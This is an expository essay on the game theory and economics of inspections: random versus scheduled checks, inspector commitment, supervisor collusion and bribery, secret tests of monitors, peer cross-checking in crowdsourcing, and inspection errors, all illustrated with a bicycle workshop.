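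Looser patterns have the same weakness. Suppose the owner picks wheels at random but thinks it unfair to check the same assembler twice in a day. An assembler whom she checks at nine in the morning can then skip every tightening until he goes home. To deter him all day, she has to keep the chance of a check at 5% or more whatever has happened so far. She could roll a twenty-sided die for each wheel and check the wheel if she rolls a 1. Obeying the die is hard because, if the method works, she keeps making checks that find nothing wrong.

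### The inspection game

Game theorists study this difficulty with the inspection game, a model in which an inspector chooses when to inspect and the inspected party chooses when to break the rules. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. Suppose a check costs the owner $4 of her time, and a loose wheel that reaches a customer costs her $80 in repairs and refunds. She doesn't keep the $200 penalty. The table gives the result for each wheel in dollars, with the assembler's figure first.

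| | Owner checks | Owner does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Assembler tightens the wheel | 0, −4 | 0, −0 |
| Assembler skips the tightening | −190, −4 | 10, −80 |

For every pair of fixed choices in this table, one side gains by changing. If the assembler always tightens, the owner saves $4 by not checking. If she never checks, he gains $10 by skipping. If he always skips, she checks, and then he goes back to tightening. The game settles only when each side chooses at random, with odds that leave the other nothing to gain by changing.

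Let p be the chance of a check and y the share of wheels that the assembler skips. Skipping earns him 10 − 200p on average and tightening earns him 0, so he is indifferent when p = 10/200, or 5%. A check costs the owner 4, and not checking costs her 80y, so she is indifferent when y = 4/80, also 5%. In general,

p = b/F and y = c/v,

where c is the cost of a check and v is the value of catching a violation.

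The penalty F appears only in the formula for how often the owner checks. If she raises it to $2,000, she checks 0.5% of wheels instead of 5%, and assemblers still skip 5% of the tightenings. A heavier penalty at first makes them more careful, but then her checks find less, so she checks less often until skipping is worthwhile again. She can reduce violations only by changing her own payoffs. If a check cost $2 instead of $4, the share of loose wheels would fall to 2.5%.

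Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, credit George Tsebelis with bringing this argument into the study of crime, where it implies that harsher sentences reduce policing and leave the crime rate unchanged. That result depends on who gets the fine. In their version of the game the inspector collects it, so a larger fine makes each catch more valuable to the inspector, and violations fall. If the bicycle owner kept the $200, catching a loose wheel would be worth $280 to her, and assemblers would skip only 1.4% of tightenings.

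The 5% can also be the share of violators in a large population, rather than each assembler's own chance of skipping a tightening. Kolokoltsov and colleagues use it this way, and in their model people copy whoever seems to be doing better. One assembler in twenty might skip every tightening while the others skip none, and the owner would face the same odds if she could not tell which one he was.

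### Arms control and the advantage of going first

The study of inspection games began during the Cold War. Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), written for the RAND Corporation, considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products of an assembly line under a treaty limiting military production, or tremors under a ban on nuclear tests. In games of this kind, the inspected country can count the inspections, so it knows when the inspector has none left.

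Suppose a treaty allows one inspection, two suspicious tremors will occur, and the country can hide at most one test among them. The country scores 1 for an undetected test, −1 for a test that the inspector catches and 0 for no test. Let p be the chance that the inspector examines the first tremor. A country that tests at the first tremor scores 1 − 2p on average. A country that waits can test safely if the inspection has been used, and otherwise does best not to test, so it averages p. Setting p at 1/3 holds the country's average score to 1/3, the lowest the inspector can achieve. If the inspector were equally likely to examine either tremor, a country that waited would average 1/2. With three tremors, the best chances of inspecting the first, second and third are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, because an unused inspection also deters tests at later tremors.

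In Dresher's model, the inspector wants exactly the opposite of what the country wants. In most inspections, though, both sides are worse off when the inspector catches a violation than when there is no violation. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, allowed for this shared interest. He noticed that the inspector can announce in advance how likely an inspection is, while the other side cannot openly threaten to violate because it has already promised to obey.

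In the workshop, this asymmetry is worth $3,760 a week. Without an announcement, the owner makes 50 checks for $200 in a week of a thousand wheels, and the assemblers skip 50 tightenings. She catches two or three of these, and the rest cost her about $3,800 in refunds. Her total is $4,000, the same as if she had checked every wheel. If she announces that she will check 6% of wheels and the assemblers believe her, each skipped tightening would cost an assembler $12 on average and gain him $10, so they tighten every wheel. She then pays $240 for 60 checks and nothing for refunds. The saving takes only ten extra checks a week, but she must really make all 60, even though she knows they will find nothing.

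A heavier penalty also helps an owner who can commit to an inspection rate. With a $2,000 fine, she could announce a rate of 0.6% and pay $24 a week. Becker's case for large fines and rare checks therefore works only if the authority keeps to its announced rate, rather than deciding each day whether a check is worth the trouble. In their survey *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) conclude that this kind of commitment, called leadership, is a natural fit for inspection problems. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, extended it to inspections that sometimes raise false alarms. They found that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party still obeys the rules.

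The owner at the top of the Calvo and Wellisz hierarchy faces the same temptation. In the example with four subordinates, each works 80% of the week because he expects a one-in-four chance of a check. If the owner secretly spent the week building bicycles, she would earn $3,000 and lose only about $190 in pay that her checks would have let her withhold. Her supervisors would risk being caught if they did this, but nobody checks her. Keeping the firm's profit gives her a reason to go on checking only if her subordinates would notice that she had stopped.

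### Incentives or information

If the inspector can commit to any schedule, whether she should choose fixed or random dates depends on what she wants from inspections. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies a firm whose quality is either high or low. The public learns the firm's quality only from inspections, and the firm earns more when the public thinks better of it.

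Take a restaurant kitchen. Now and then something disturbs its routine, such as a new cook or a broken fridge, and afterwards the kitchen is either clean or dirty until the next disturbance. It is more likely to end up clean if the restaurant is making an effort at that moment. Effort today therefore pays only if today's condition lasts until an inspector sees it. If the next inspection is T years away, the restaurant has to scale down the benefit of effort by a factor

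e^(−(r+λ)T),

where λ is the yearly rate of disturbances and r is the rate at which the restaurant discounts future income. It makes a full effort as long as the average of this factor, over all the dates when the inspector might come, never falls below a threshold q. The threshold rises with the cost of effort. The table uses r + λ = 2 and q = 0.5.

| Schedule | Inspections a year | Factor just after an inspection | Factor just before the next | When the restaurant makes an effort |
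|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same date every year | 1.0 | 0.14 | 1 | Last 18 weeks of the year |
| Every 18 weeks | 2.9 | 0.50 | 1 | Always |
| Random, at a constant rate | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Always |

If the inspector comes on a fixed date each year, the kitchen slacks for eight months and then cleans up for her visit, behaviour that Varas and colleagues call window dressing. Fixed inspections every 18 weeks prevent this, but they give the restaurant just enough reason to work on the day after an inspection and far more than enough on the day before the next. Random inspections at a constant rate make a visit equally likely every day, so the inspector never pays for more pressure than she needs. Varas and colleagues prove that this is the cheapest way to keep a firm at full effort when incentives are all that matters. Their rate is (r + λ)q/(1 − q), which gives the two inspections a year in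 the table.

Inspections may also be useful for what they reveal. A school regulator, for instance, can use them to direct pupils to better schools. Suppose λ is 1.9 and a restaurant that makes a full effort has an 80% chance of being clean after each disturbance. A week after an inspector finds it dirty, the chance that it is now clean is only 3%, so she would learn almost nothing from another visit. After six months the chance is 49%, and she would learn a great deal. If inspections are random and average two a year, about 15% come within a month of the previous one. Varas and colleagues find that if the restaurant would make a full effort anyway, inspections should come at fixed dates, far enough apart for each visit to be worth its cost.

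When both aims matter, the best policy can combine scheduled and random inspections. After each inspection, the firm gets a quiet period with no visits. When that period ends, the inspector visits some firms at once and moves the others into a pool for random inspection. If the quiet period in the restaurant example lasts nine weeks, she has to visit 41% of restaurants when it ends and inspect the rest at random, at a rate of two a year each. Each restaurant then gets about 2.1 inspections a year, slightly more than with purely random visits, but none comes too soon to be informative.

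If inspections are cheap, the regulator wants to inspect so often for her own information that the firm has enough reason to work even if it knows the dates. If inspections are expensive, or effort is costly for the firm, she does better with random visits. Actual practice roughly fits this pattern, though other explanations are possible. American restaurants get surprise hygiene inspections, while an aircraft in the United States must pass an inspection every twelve months to fly legally. Aircraft owners already have strong reasons to avoid a crash, and the authorities badly want to know about a cracked part.

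### Jobs that can end before the check

In the restaurant model, the firm is always still operating when the inspector arrives, but many jobs end early, either because the work succeeds or because something breaks. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) describes a 2023 model of such jobs by Ball and Knoepfle. In that model, random inspections give the best incentives when a worker has to avoid a breakdown, and inspections on fixed dates are best when he has to achieve a breakthrough.

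Two employees of the bicycle firm show why. Suppose that a check reveals any earlier shirking, and that the owner then dismisses the shirker. One employee is an engineer designing a new gear hub, and his job ends when the project does. The project ends for outside reasons, such as a cancelled budget, at a rate of once a year. If he works, he also finishes it at a rate of once a year, so it lasts six months on average instead of a year. The job is worth $80,000 a year to him if he works and $100,000 if he idles. Working is therefore worth $40,000 in total and idling $100,000.

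A mechanic looks after the paint oven. His job, too, ends for outside reasons at a rate of once a year. If he neglects the oven, it breaks down at a rate of once a year, and a breakdown also ends his job. The job is worth $40,000 a year to him if he does it properly and $100,000 a year if he spends his time on private repairs. In total, neglect is worth $50,000 to him and honest work is worth $40,000.

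A shirker who is checked loses everything he could still expect to get. Deterring the engineer takes a 60% chance of a check if he idles, because idling would gain him $60,000 out of $100,000. For the mechanic, 20% is enough. The longest fixed intervals that deter them are 27 weeks for the engineer and 42 for the mechanic.

| | Engineer | Mechanic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a shirker is still in the job at the first fixed date | 60% | 20% |
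| Chance that an honest worker is still in the job then | 36% | 45% |
| Checks per honest worker, fixed dates | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Checks per honest worker, random dates | 0.75 | 0.50 |

An idle engineer drags out his project, so he will probably still be working on it when a distant fixed inspection date arrives. An honest engineer's project will probably have ended by then, through success or cancellation, so the owner won't need to check it. A distant fixed date therefore deters idling while rarely requiring the owner to inspect honest engineers.

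The reverse is true for the mechanic. A negligent mechanic's oven has probably failed before week 42, so a check on that date hardly worries him, and the owner pays for it mostly when the mechanic is honest. A random check worries him more because it may come next week, while he still has a job to lose. The owner would like to mix very early checks with very late ones, but a mechanic who got through the early weeks would then know he was safe for a long time. Keeping the rate of checks constant avoids this.

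The engineer's result also depends on inspections revealing past idleness. If he could hide six months of idleness with a week of frantic drawing, he would be in the same position as the restaurant, and a fixed inspection date would again encourage him to rush at the end.

### An inspector nobody can see

In both models, random schedules have an advantage only if the inspector carries them out. Achim and Knoepfle do not assume that the inspector will. In their model, a firm knows whether it complies with a regulation and reports this to an authority, which can verify the report only through a costly inspection. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning about self-reports without enough oversight. By 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work, and two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

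Achim and Knoepfle look for the cheapest arrangement in which the firm makes a full effort and always reports truthfully, even though the authority cannot bind itself in advance. While the firm reports compliance, the authority inspects at fixed intervals. While the firm reports a breach, it pays fines and the authority doesn't inspect. The firm also pays a lump sum when it admits a breach. This sum is smaller soon after an inspection and grows as the next one approaches. If it weren't smaller early on, a firm might hide a breach and hope to repair it before the next inspection.

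The authority inspects on the expected day, even though it already knows that the firm is telling the truth, because the firm would notice a missed inspection, conclude that nobody is checking, and stop making an effort. That would hurt the authority more than inspecting. If inspections came at random, the firm could not tell whether the authority was skipping them or the firm had just been lucky, so the authority could skip visits for some time without consequence. Achim and Knoepfle prove that an authority that cannot commit to an inspection plan in advance saves nothing by randomizing.

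They also prove that commitment would make random inspections cheaper, so their result doesn't contradict the finding of Varas and colleagues. For example, suppose disturbances come twice a year, effort restores compliance nine times in ten, both sides discount the future at 10% a year, and the heaviest penalty equals fifteen years of effort costs. Their formulas then give a fixed inspection every eight and a half months. An authority that could commit to a constant random rate would need to inspect a compliant firm about once every 34 months.

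Several arrangements can supply some of this commitment. Varas and colleagues suggest that an inspector who oversees many firms could promise to inspect a fixed fraction of them each period. Each firm's date would stay uncertain, but anyone could count the total. Achim and Knoepfle add that the results must be public for this to work, and give the example of an online database in which the American environmental agency recorded over 44,000 inspected facilities in a year. They also point to German banking supervision, where one body schedules the audits and another carries them out, so the scheduler doesn't bear their cost. Hiring an outside firm to do all the inspections would not help, since that firm would also be tempted to skip them.

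### Fixed dates and random samples

An inspector can also keep the date predictable but hide what she will examine. Varas and colleagues mention the American board that oversees company auditors. It inspects audit firms every year or every three years, depending on their size, and examines a random sample of the audits each has completed. An audit firm can see whether the inspectors come when they are due, but it cannot improve its completed audits before they arrive.

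The bicycle owner can do the same. She could announce that every Friday afternoon she will pick 60 of the week's thousand wheels at random and test them in front of the assemblers. They would see her make all 60 checks, so they would have no reason to doubt that she keeps her promise. Each wheel would still have a 6% chance of being tested, and the assemblers would have finished it before they learned whether it was picked.

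This works only when she is checking finished work. If she wants to know whether an assembler wears his safety goggles, or whether a supervisor really watches his team, a Friday visit shows only how they behave on Fridays. She has to check such behavior at unexpected times, and the people she checks have to take her word for how often she looks.

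## Making supervisors report honestly

In a tall firm, supervisors do most of the checking, and the Calvo and Wellisz model assumes that they tell the owner what they find. But suppose a supervisor on a fixed wage catches an assembler with a loose wheel. A report would cost the assembler $200 and earn the supervisor nothing, so even a small bribe can prevent it. If the bribe is $20, the assembler's effective penalty F falls from $200 to $20. If the assembler gains b = $10 by skipping the tightening, the condition pF ≥ b then requires a check on every second wheel instead of every twentieth.

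Economists call an agreement of this kind collusion. Tirole's working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985; later version published 1986) builds a theory of organizations around it. In one example, a production engineer samples the pieces a worker makes and reports the number of faulty ones to an owner who cannot judge quality herself. If the engineer and the worker cannot pay each other, the owner only needs to pay the engineer a fixed salary. He then has no reason to lie, and he accepts less than he would if his pay varied. If they can pay each other secretly, the engineer will send whichever report earns the two of them the most in total, and they will split the money. The owner has nothing else to compare the report with, so it is useless to her and she would not hire him.

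Tirole thought the hidden payments would mostly be favours, not cash. He cited the work of the French sociologist Michel Crozier as evidence that supervisors protect their subordinates. Crozier studied an accounting agency in Paris and the state tobacco monopoly, and found it very hard to get information from foremen about their shops because the foremen usually sided with the workers. Two case studies cannot show how common this is, and a foreman may keep quiet out of sympathy, without any deal.

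### What honesty costs

Mookherjee describes the 1986 version of the model, in which a worker's output depends on luck as well as effort. Suppose the bicycle firm receives good batches of parts, which are easy to assemble, and bad batches, which are not. An assembler sees which kind he has before he decides how hard to work, but the owner sees only how much he produces. With a good batch, he could take it easy, produce what a hard worker would get out of a bad batch, and blame the parts. To prevent this, the owner has to pay him, say, $100 more in a week with good parts than it would take to compensate him for his effort.

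A supervisor sometimes finds proof of what the parts were like, which he can hide but not forge. When he proves that a batch was good, the owner no longer has to let the assembler keep the extra $100. She hires a supervisor to save that money. The assembler would therefore pay the supervisor up to $100 to claim he found nothing.

The owner can outbid him by paying the supervisor $100 for each proof of a good batch. If proof turns up in one week out of four, the rewards average $25 a week, and she can cut the supervisor's salary by the same amount. A supervisor who cares only about his average pay is no worse off, so the owner gets honest reports at no extra cost. Tirole's solution in that case amounts to selling the firm to the supervisor.

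A supervisor who dislikes risk wants compensation for an uneven income. Suppose his satisfaction is the square root of his weekly pay and he could earn a steady $1,000 elsewhere. The owner has to pay him about 50 cents a week more on average if the stake is $100, and about $38 more if it is $1,000, so she also has a reason to shrink the stake. She can do this by expecting less from assemblers with bad parts. Pretending to have bad parts then saves less effort, so she can reduce the extra $100, though output falls. With a supervisor who cannot bear any risk, she has to give up the assembler's extra pay altogether. Even then, a supervisor who costs little is worth hiring, because he will still bring her proof of bad batches, which the assembler wants her to see.

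The owner can pay supervisors for findings only when the findings are hard to fake. Otherwise, a supervisor might loosen a few wheels himself and collect the rewards. The model has just one supervisor, but a large firm has several layers of them. If each layer needs the same small premium, the cost is a constant share of output and the firm can keep growing, much as it can with shirking supervisors in the Calvo and Wellisz model.

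### Checking two layers down

The owner can verify supervisors' reports, rather than pay for honest ones, by retesting some of the wheels they have passed. If she is the only one who does this, it soon stops working as the firm adds layers. Suppose every overseer, including her, has ten direct subordinates and can make 50 checks a week, and she spends a tenth of her checks on retests. In a firm of three layers, her five retests a week cover ten supervisors, so each is retested every two weeks. With four layers, there are a hundred supervisors directly above the assemblers, and each is retested every 20 weeks. With five layers, the gap is almost four years.

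The chance stays the same if everyone with a supervisor below them does some re-checking. Let c be the number of checks an overseer can make in a week and r the share that he spends two layers down, on the people his subordinates have checked. He makes rc re-checks, spread over s subordinates, so each supervisor faces

rc/s

re-checks a week. With the numbers above this is 5/10, or one every two weeks. The number of layers does not appear in the formula. Re-checking leaves each overseer with nine tenths of his time for direct checks, so he needs a slightly narrower span to check each subordinate as often as before. This raises the cost of supervision by the same proportion at every size. As long as the owner still gains from a layer after paying for it, the firm has no size limit.

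However, the deterrent may be weak. Each supervisor makes 45 direct checks a week and is re-checked once every two weeks on average, so a false report has only about a 1.1% chance of exposure. To turn down a bribe, he must stand to lose about ninety times as much. An assembler facing a $200 fine would pay up to $200 to avoid it, so the supervisor's job would have to be worth $18,000 more to him than his next one. In general, the chance of exposure is r/((1 − r)s), where r is the share of time overseers spend on re-checks and s is the span. If overseers spent half their time on re-checks, the chance would be 10%, and a potential loss of ten times the bribe would be enough to deter him. With a span of five, they would need to spend only a third of their time on re-checks to reach 10%.

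A supervisor could also bribe the person who re-checks him. But someone one layer higher re-checks that person's reports, and so on up to the owner, who would be cheating herself if she took a bribe. A deal involving several layers at once would be harder to detect. Re-checks also work only when there is still something to examine. A re-checker can find a loose wheel days later, but can't tell whether a worker was idle on a past afternoon.

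### Comparing reports

In Saikat Datta's model, a firm that judges supervisors by the output of the people below them can keep growing if nobody colludes. But Datta's survey, *On Control Losses in Hierarchies*, concludes that collusion strains the firm enough to limit its size. In Datta's example, as Mookherjee describes it, overseers at successive layers audit the assemblers in a division, so a supervisor who hides something risks contradicting another overseer's report. Such contradictions become less likely as the firm grows.

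A plausible reason is that the audits rarely overlap in a large division. Suppose two overseers, one above the other, each test 50 wheels a week, picked at random from the same division. If the division builds 1,000 wheels a week, they will both test two or three of the same wheels each week on average. If it builds 100,000, they will both test the same wheel about once in 40 weeks. Divisions get this large only near the top of the hierarchy, where a dishonest manager does the most damage.

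In Masatoshi Tsumagari's 1999 model, the owner compares the reports of supervisors with overlapping territories, and collusion does not limit the firm's size. If each supervisor shares two of his ten assemblers with the next supervisor, a shared assembler who wants to hide a loose wheel has to bribe both. As the firm grows, it adds supervisors at the end of the row. The existing supervisors keep the same neighbours and overlap, so the chance that reports contradict each other does not fall.

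The two models disagree because their firms grow in different directions. In Datta's, supervisors can only handle limited spans, so the firm has to add layers, and the comparisons that expose lying get rarer with each added layer. In Tsumagari's, the number of comparisons for each supervisor is fixed. Re-checks two layers down also keep that number fixed, even in a tall firm, because no overseer has to watch more than the same few people. Tsumagari's arrangement relies on somebody being able to compare every pair of reports. That takes much less time than inspecting wheels, and a computer could often do it, but an owner who read ten thousand pairs of reports a week would have little time for anything else.

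Mookherjee thinks collusion probably helps explain why larger organizations tend to be less productive and why middle managers earn so much. He adds that economists still lack workable models in which collusion and supervision together determine a firm's size.

### Outside auditors

Side deals are easier between people who will meet again, since a supervisor can return a favour next month. Tirole saw this as a drawback of long working relationships, and as one explanation for consulting firms and for corps of civil servants who move from post to post. Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée added outside auditors to his model in 1993. According to Mookherjee, the outside auditors cross-check the reports of internal auditors, who may be colluding with the workers.

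They asked how to expose a false report, not how large a firm could grow. An outside auditor would help with size in one respect. The owner's time is limited, but she can buy more auditing as she hires more supervisors, so the chance that someone re-checks a given report need not fall. The cost of auditing would then grow in step with the firm. But auditors are supervisors too, and someone has to make sure that they look carefully and report truthfully. Their honesty may depend on who chooses and pays them, a problem that researchers tackled in an experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India.

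### Secret tests

A supervisor may also send false reports because he never looked. A fixed wage gives him no reason to lie, but no reason to check either. Rahman (2010) proposed a contract for this case in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012. In his example, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will always report one, and if she pays a bonus for reporting none, he never will. So she sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

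Rahman's main model replaces the till with a worker. The owner sometimes secretly asks the worker to shirk, and pays the monitor for reporting it. In the bicycle firm, suppose that checking a wheel takes a supervisor effort worth $4 and that the owner asks assemblers to leave one wheel in twenty loose. She pays the supervisor $80 if he reports a wheel as loose when she had asked for that, $4.21 if he reports it as sound when she had not, and nothing otherwise. His average result per wheel is as follows.

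| What the supervisor does | Average pay | Cost of effort | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and reports the truth | $8 | $4 | $4 |
| Reports "sound" without looking | $4 | $0 | $4 |
| Reports "loose" without looking | $4 | $0 | $4 |

If each prize is a few cents larger, the supervisor does best to check. The owner can also make the tests rarer without paying more on average. If she asks for one loose wheel in a thousand, the prize for finding it has to be $4,000, and honest checking still costs her $8 a wheel. Nearly all the wheels are then tight from the start. Rahman acknowledges that payments this large may not be feasible. He also points out that a test need not spoil any work. The owner could ask instead for a chalk mark inside the rim, which a supervisor would see only if he took the wheel down.

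Real organizations use similar tests. The US airport security agency tries to smuggle weapons past its own inspectors and displays images of bombs on their screens. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether they hand in the full amount. Shops hire people to pose as customers.

Secret tests work against laziness, but Rahman notes that his contract is open to collusion. If the assembler tells the supervisor what the owner asked for, the supervisor can collect his prize without looking, and neither has to work. The owner could prevent this by loosening the wheels herself, as Ann does when she takes the money herself. Bribery would still be a problem. An assembler who offers money to hide a loose wheel reveals that it is not a test, so the supervisor knows he would earn nothing by reporting it.

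If laziness is the only danger, the contract need not limit the firm's size. Each supervisor needs tests at a steady rate, so the number of tests grows with the firm and the owner cannot arrange them all. But every manager could arrange tests among the assemblers two layers below him, and the arithmetic of re-checks would apply again. The managers would have to keep the tests secret.

### Bribes that are hard to price

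*Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) studies how to make bribing a supervisor too expensive. Suppose an assembler can make $100 by swapping good hubs for cheap ones, and a report would cost him $200. His supervisor always notices the swap. If the supervisor hides it, the owner finds out one time in ten and dismisses him. If the supervisor's job is worth $1,000 more to him than his next one would be, hiding the swap costs him $100 on average, so he won't accept a smaller bribe. A $100 bribe takes the assembler's whole gain, so the swap isn't worthwhile. If all supervisors earn the same, the owner has to give each of them this $1,000 advantage.

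Now suppose she gives it to only half of them, chosen at random, and assemblers can't tell which. A small bribe satisfies only the supervisors who don't get it. The others report the assembler, who pays the $200 penalty half the time, or $100 on average. A $100 bribe satisfies every supervisor but uses up the assembler's whole gain. Either way the assembler gains nothing from the swap, and the average advantage has fallen to $500. The best spread of advantages between $0 and $1,000 lowers the average to $307. Ortner and Chassang find that the saving exceeds 50% whenever the penalty is at least twice the gain from the offence.

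Ortner and Chassang point to a New York police operation in which officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who offered them bribes. The officers had the same role as the well-paid supervisors, since a contractor could not tell which inspectors would refuse a bribe.

Random pay fails if supervisors can prove to assemblers what they earn. It may also be unnecessary, because supervisors already differ in how much they dislike taking bribes, and assemblers may not know how strongly a particular supervisor feels. Ortner and Chassang show that adding random pay to this uncertainty can make crime more or less attractive, depending on how the dislike varies among supervisors. But if assemblers would offer bribes of no more than half the penalty when all supervisors earn the same, some form of unequal pay does better.

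The owner can't judge a new pay scheme by the total number of reports, because a fall could mean less cheating or more bribery. She can learn more by raising or lowering the pay of a few supervisors and, before the assemblers adjust their behavior, comparing how often those supervisors report. If a small change in the pay scheme would produce more reports while assemblers behave as before, it will reduce cheating.

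Random pay cuts the cost of keeping supervisors honest by the same proportion at any firm size, as long as the owner's chance of discovering a false report (one in ten here) does not fall as the firm grows. Someone still has to find the false reports, so random pay can supplement re-checks but not replace them.

### Workers who check one another

Firms that hire through crowdsourcing sites, where thousands of people do small online tasks, can do without supervisors. *Optimal Contracting with Costly State Verification, with an Application to Crowdsourcing* (Bohren and Kravitz, 2016) considers a website that pays people to flag objectionable images. Looking at an image takes effort worth 2 cents to the worker, and 95% of images are acceptable, so someone who always clicks "acceptable" is usually right. Checking an answer takes as much effort as producing it, so the site gives some images to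 a second worker and compares the answers.

Suppose the second worker sees one image in ten, and the site pays only when there is a second answer and it matches. It pays $4 for a match on "objectionable" and 21 cents for a match on "acceptable". A worker who looks at the image earns 4 cents on average and puts in effort worth 2 cents. A worker who always clicks "acceptable" earns 2 cents with no effort. Both come out 2 cents ahead, so slightly higher payments make looking the better choice. As in Rahman's contract, the site pays twice the value of the effort for honest work, no matter how rarely it compares answers. It can remove most of this premium by giving each worker ten images and paying only if all ten match, which brings the cost per image close to 2 cents.

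This contract pays nothing to workers whose answers nobody compared, so the site could save money by hiding comparisons or not making them. An earlier version, *Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable* (Bohren and Kravitz, 2013), requires the site to pay everyone whose answers it has not contradicted. With one image per worker, the site then has to pay each worker 40 cents, because someone who never looks loses his pay only 5% of the time. It needs two workers for every image, so each image costs 80 cents. With ten images per worker, the site does best to get a second opinion on about four images in five. Someone who never looks then has about a 37% chance of a mismatch, and the cost falls to just under 10 cents an image.

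Both versions find that a separate class of checkers would cost more. If the site told some workers that they were the second to see an image, they would know that a comparison was certain and would accept lower pay. But the first workers would know that theirs was less likely, and they would need a raise that outweighs the saving. Instead, the workers check each other, or in the earlier version's words, "the monitor of the monitor is the monitored". Without layers of supervisors, there is no chain along which control could weaken, and an image costs the same to check whether the site handles a thousand or a billion. The arrangement suits anonymous workers who don't know whose answers the site will compare with theirs, whereas two assemblers at neighbouring benches could agree to pass each other's wheels.

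Paying workers when their answers match can fail even if they are strangers who never talk. If everyone clicks "acceptable" on every image, all the answers match and everyone gets paid. Crowdsourcing firms often mix in images whose correct answer they already know, and workers who never look will fail on these. But the site learns nothing new from known images. If two workers each label ten images and two of each worker's ten are known, the site gets labels for 16 new images. If no images are known but the workers overlap on two, they have the same reason to be careful and the site gets labels for 18. Bohren and Kravitz therefore prefer to compare workers' answers, adding some known images to rule out the outcome in which nobody looks.

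In their main model, a worker who looks at an image always classifies it correctly, so an honest worker never loses pay. If careful workers sometimes make mistakes, two of them can disagree and both go unpaid. The earlier version finds that the site should then compare answers less often.

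## Inspectors who make mistakes

An honest supervisor can still make mistakes, passing loose wheels or rejecting sound ones. The Calvo and Wellisz model leaves out such mistakes. In it, a check may not reach an employee, but any check that does shows exactly how much he worked. The detection rate, d, is the chance that a check flags a wheel when the assembler skipped the final tightening. The false-alarm rate, f, is the chance that it flags a wheel he tightened properly.

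An assembler who skips the tightening gains b and pays the penalty F with probability pd, so he ends up with b − pdF on average. If he does the job properly, he still pays F with probability pf and ends up with −pfF. He is careful if the second figure is at least as large as the first, which gives

p(d − f)F ≥ b.

A perfect inspector has d = 1 and f = 0, which brings back the condition pF ≥ b. Suppose that b is $10, the fine is $500 and the inspector checks 5% of wheels. If d is 0.90 and f is 0.02, skipping costs an assembler $22 more in expected fines than tightening does, so he tightens. If d is 0.55 and f is 0.40, the difference is only $3.75. Every assembler then skips the tightening, and the inspector would have to check more than 13% of wheels to stop them. If d equals f, careful and careless assemblers are equally likely to pay, so no number of checks and no penalty will make anyone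 careful. (An owner who only wants to know how many wheels are loose can correct her estimate for an inspector's errors, but that gives the assemblers no reason to tighten them.)

A false alarm weakens deterrence as much as a missed fault does. In their dictionary article *Law, Public Enforcement of*, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) credit this result to a 1986 paper by Png and add that wrongful penalties discourage people from useful activities. If the owner checks just often enough to deter, a careful assembler loses bf/(d − f) per wheel, which is 23 cents with the good inspector and $26.67 with the bad one. At 40 wheels a week, the bad inspector costs him about $1,067, more than his $900 weekly wage.

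An inspector can usually trade one error for the other by asking for more or less proof. Suppose he has d = 0.69 and f = 0.31 if he condemns every doubtful wheel, and d = 0.15 and f = 0.02 if he condemns only those he is nearly sure about. The cautious rule needs about three times as many checks to deter (15.4% of wheels instead of 5.3%). But it cuts wrongful fines from an average of $8.16 a wheel to $1.54, so the owner may prefer it if her assemblers can easily find other jobs.

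The two errors count equally only for people who care only about their average income. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) shows that false alarms do more damage when people dislike risk. A wrongly fined assembler has no gain from shirking to soften the loss, so the same fine hurts him more. In the paper's two laboratory experiments, participants chose whether to steal from one another under different chances of each error. Both errors weakened deterrence, and false alarms weakened it more. The difference disappeared once the experimenters held constant the expected benefit of stealing, adjusted for risk aversion. The participants therefore did not seem to react to injustice itself, though colleagues who work together for years might.

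Some false alarms don't weaken deterrence. Rizzolli and Stanca cite Lando's argument about mistaken identity. An inspector may find a loose wheel but blame the wrong assembler. The innocent man ran that risk however carefully he worked, so he has as much reason to be careful as before. But the real culprit escapes, which lowers d.

### Work the inspector cannot see

An inspector may judge some of an assembler's tasks far better than others. Suppose the assembler must also grease the bearings inside the hub, which nobody can see without taking the hub apart. Then d − f might be 0.88 for the spokes and zero for the grease. Checking the spokes does not improve the greasing and may make it worse.

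*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses the debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing to concentrate on the basic skills tested. Some teachers also cheated. In 1989, a ninth-grade geography teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

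In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker cares how much he works in total but not which task he works on, and he will do a certain amount without any reward. Suppose an assembler on a fixed wage will willingly work 30 hours a week, and he follows the owner's instructions to spend 20 hours on spokes and 10 on hubs. If the owner starts to fine him for loose spokes, he moves all his time to the spokes, perhaps adding a few hours, because working on hubs doesn't reduce his fines. If a bicycle with ungreased hubs is worthless, the owner now gets nothing of value from his work. They prove that she does better to pay a fixed wage with no reward or penalty for the spokes, even if she can measure them perfectly and he doesn't mind risk.

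This result depends on two strong assumptions. If assemblers did nothing without an incentive, a fixed wage would get her neither tight spokes nor greased hubs. And if dry bearings only made a bicycle wear out sooner, she might accept some of them in exchange for tighter spokes. The result fits jobs that people do fairly willingly and in which the hidden part is essential.

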